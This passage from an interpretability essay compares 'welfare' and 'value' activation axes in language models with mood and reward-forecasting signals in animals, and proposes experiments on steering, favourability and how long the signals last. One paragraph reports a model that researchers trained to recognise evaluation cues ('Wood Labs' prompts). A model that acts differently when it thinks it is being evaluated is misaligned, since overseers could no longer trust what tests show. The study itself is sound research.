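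Williams also lists effects of mood that nobody has tested for these axes. Animals and people in a bad mood pay more attention to threats, recall more bad events, react more strongly to losses and interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically. The last effect would be easy to test by collecting short texts that the model classifies as positive about half the time, then steering the model along an axis and checking whether that proportion changes. Williams warns that a change would not be conclusive, because descriptions of gloomy people are common in training text and the model might just be imitating one.

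The same article describes work by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that reflects which tasks a model prefers. Steering along it changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering a larger Qwen model had no effect. So steering along a direction can change a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on that direction. Removing the welfare axis or the value axis would show whether a model's usual confidence and persistence depend on it.

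### The model's own success and the richness of its surroundings

For a language model, a favourable environment might be a conversation in which the problems are easy or the grader is generous. An axis that reflects success on the current attempt will often be higher in such a conversation, because the model succeeds more often there. To tell whether an axis reflects the current attempt or the favourability of the conversation, an experimenter has to vary the two independently.

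Suppose easy and hard conversations are equally common, and the model solves 90% of the problems in easy ones and 20% in hard ones. A promising intermediate result appears in 80% of attempts that will succeed and 30% of those that will fail. Bayes' rule gives the chance of success in each situation, first for a forecaster that considers only the current attempt, then for one that also knows whether the conversation is easy or hard.

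| Conversation | Promising result in this attempt? | Forecast from the attempt alone | Forecast from both | Share of problems the model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Easy | No | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Hard | Yes | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hard | No | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A signal that tracked only progress would follow the third column, and an estimate of favourability would follow the last. The best forecast of success depends on both progress and favourability, and it is higher for an unpromising attempt in an easy conversation than for a promising attempt in a hard one. A model that forecasts its own success well would therefore need to estimate favourability, for the same reason that an accurate critic does. The experiments on both axes mostly compare attempts that are going well with attempts that are going badly, so they cannot distinguish between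 the columns.

Some results from Jiang and colleagues come closer. They measured the value axis on about 57,000 real user prompts, just before the model began its reply. Value was higher for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage, and lower for open-ended or politically sensitive ones. The pretrained model did not show this pattern, so post-training must have produced it. The axis therefore reflects how promising the situation is before the model has done anything. But this information is in the prompt, just as the distance to the next patch is visible to a forager, so the model doesn't have to infer it from past rewards.

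Jiang and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign that it was being evaluated. The model scored higher on the value axis for Wood Labs prompts than for ordinary ones, but the original model did not. They suggest that the trained model may associate evaluation with expected reward, which would mean it had learned during training to estimate how rewarding a setting is. They also suggest that the difference may arise because evaluations have clearer criteria for success, and the data fit both explanations.

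The model did not have to infer its prospects of reward in Han and colleagues' maze. The replication includes one copy of the small model trained on a generous maze and another trained on a maze with few goals. But each copy encountered only one kind of maze, so it did not need to estimate which kind it was in.

### How long the signals last

Slowness is the least tested of the four requirements, partly because the methods for finding the axes tend to remove slow signals. Jiang and colleagues compared tokens from before and after the rule was met in the same paragraph. The same rewards came before both sets of tokens, so a signal that summed up those rewards would be the same in both and would cancel in the subtraction. Hattori and colleagues' analysis of changes between neighbouring trials in mice had the same limitation.

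For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built a second, "boundary" axis from the difference between a whole paragraph written after the first +1 and one written before it, so this axis can pick up the effect of past reward. Steering the model towards it while the model processed one of the options raised the chance of choosing that option from 38% to 44%, while steering along the value axis did not raise it. The researchers take the boundary axis to encode how good something is in general, and the value axis to encode confidence in the model's own course of action. The boundary axis is the more promising candidate for an estimate of favourability, but it reflects the difference that a single reward makes, so it may record only the last outcome.

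The welfare axis has a similar problem. Han and colleagues read the activity at the move that ended a run, and on maths questions they read it immediately after telling the model whether it was right. A signal that only registered the latest outcome would pass both checks. When a reader asked whether the directions also track the total reward of a run, Han answered that this was unknown, but expected the planned experiment to separate runs with high totals from runs with low ones. Even that result would be little evidence that the signal changes slowly. At the rewards given above, a run that crosses 30 Path squares and ends on Gold totals 17, and one that ends on Mold totals −13, so the last square accounts for nearly all of the difference. It would be more useful to compare runs that have the same final outcome but different earlier rewards.

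The value axis falls sharply before backtracking, which suggests that the signal can change within a few tokens. A signal this fast would suit a model that has to notice mistakes in the middle of a calculation. The signal could also have a slower component. Attempts with backtracking scored lower on the axis on average over long stretches, but a hard problem would produce the same pattern by repeatedly giving the model reasons for doubt.

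A better experiment would give the model a series of unrelated problems in one conversation and tell it whether each answer was right. Two conversations could end with the same problem and the same result, one after a run of successes and the other after a run of failures. If the model started the next problem with a lower value on the axis after the run of failures, and gave up sooner, the signal would have persisted beyond the tasks that caused it. The incentive to learn this depends on training. If each training episode contains only one problem, the model has as little incentive to carry an estimate forward as a bandit agent has between episodes.
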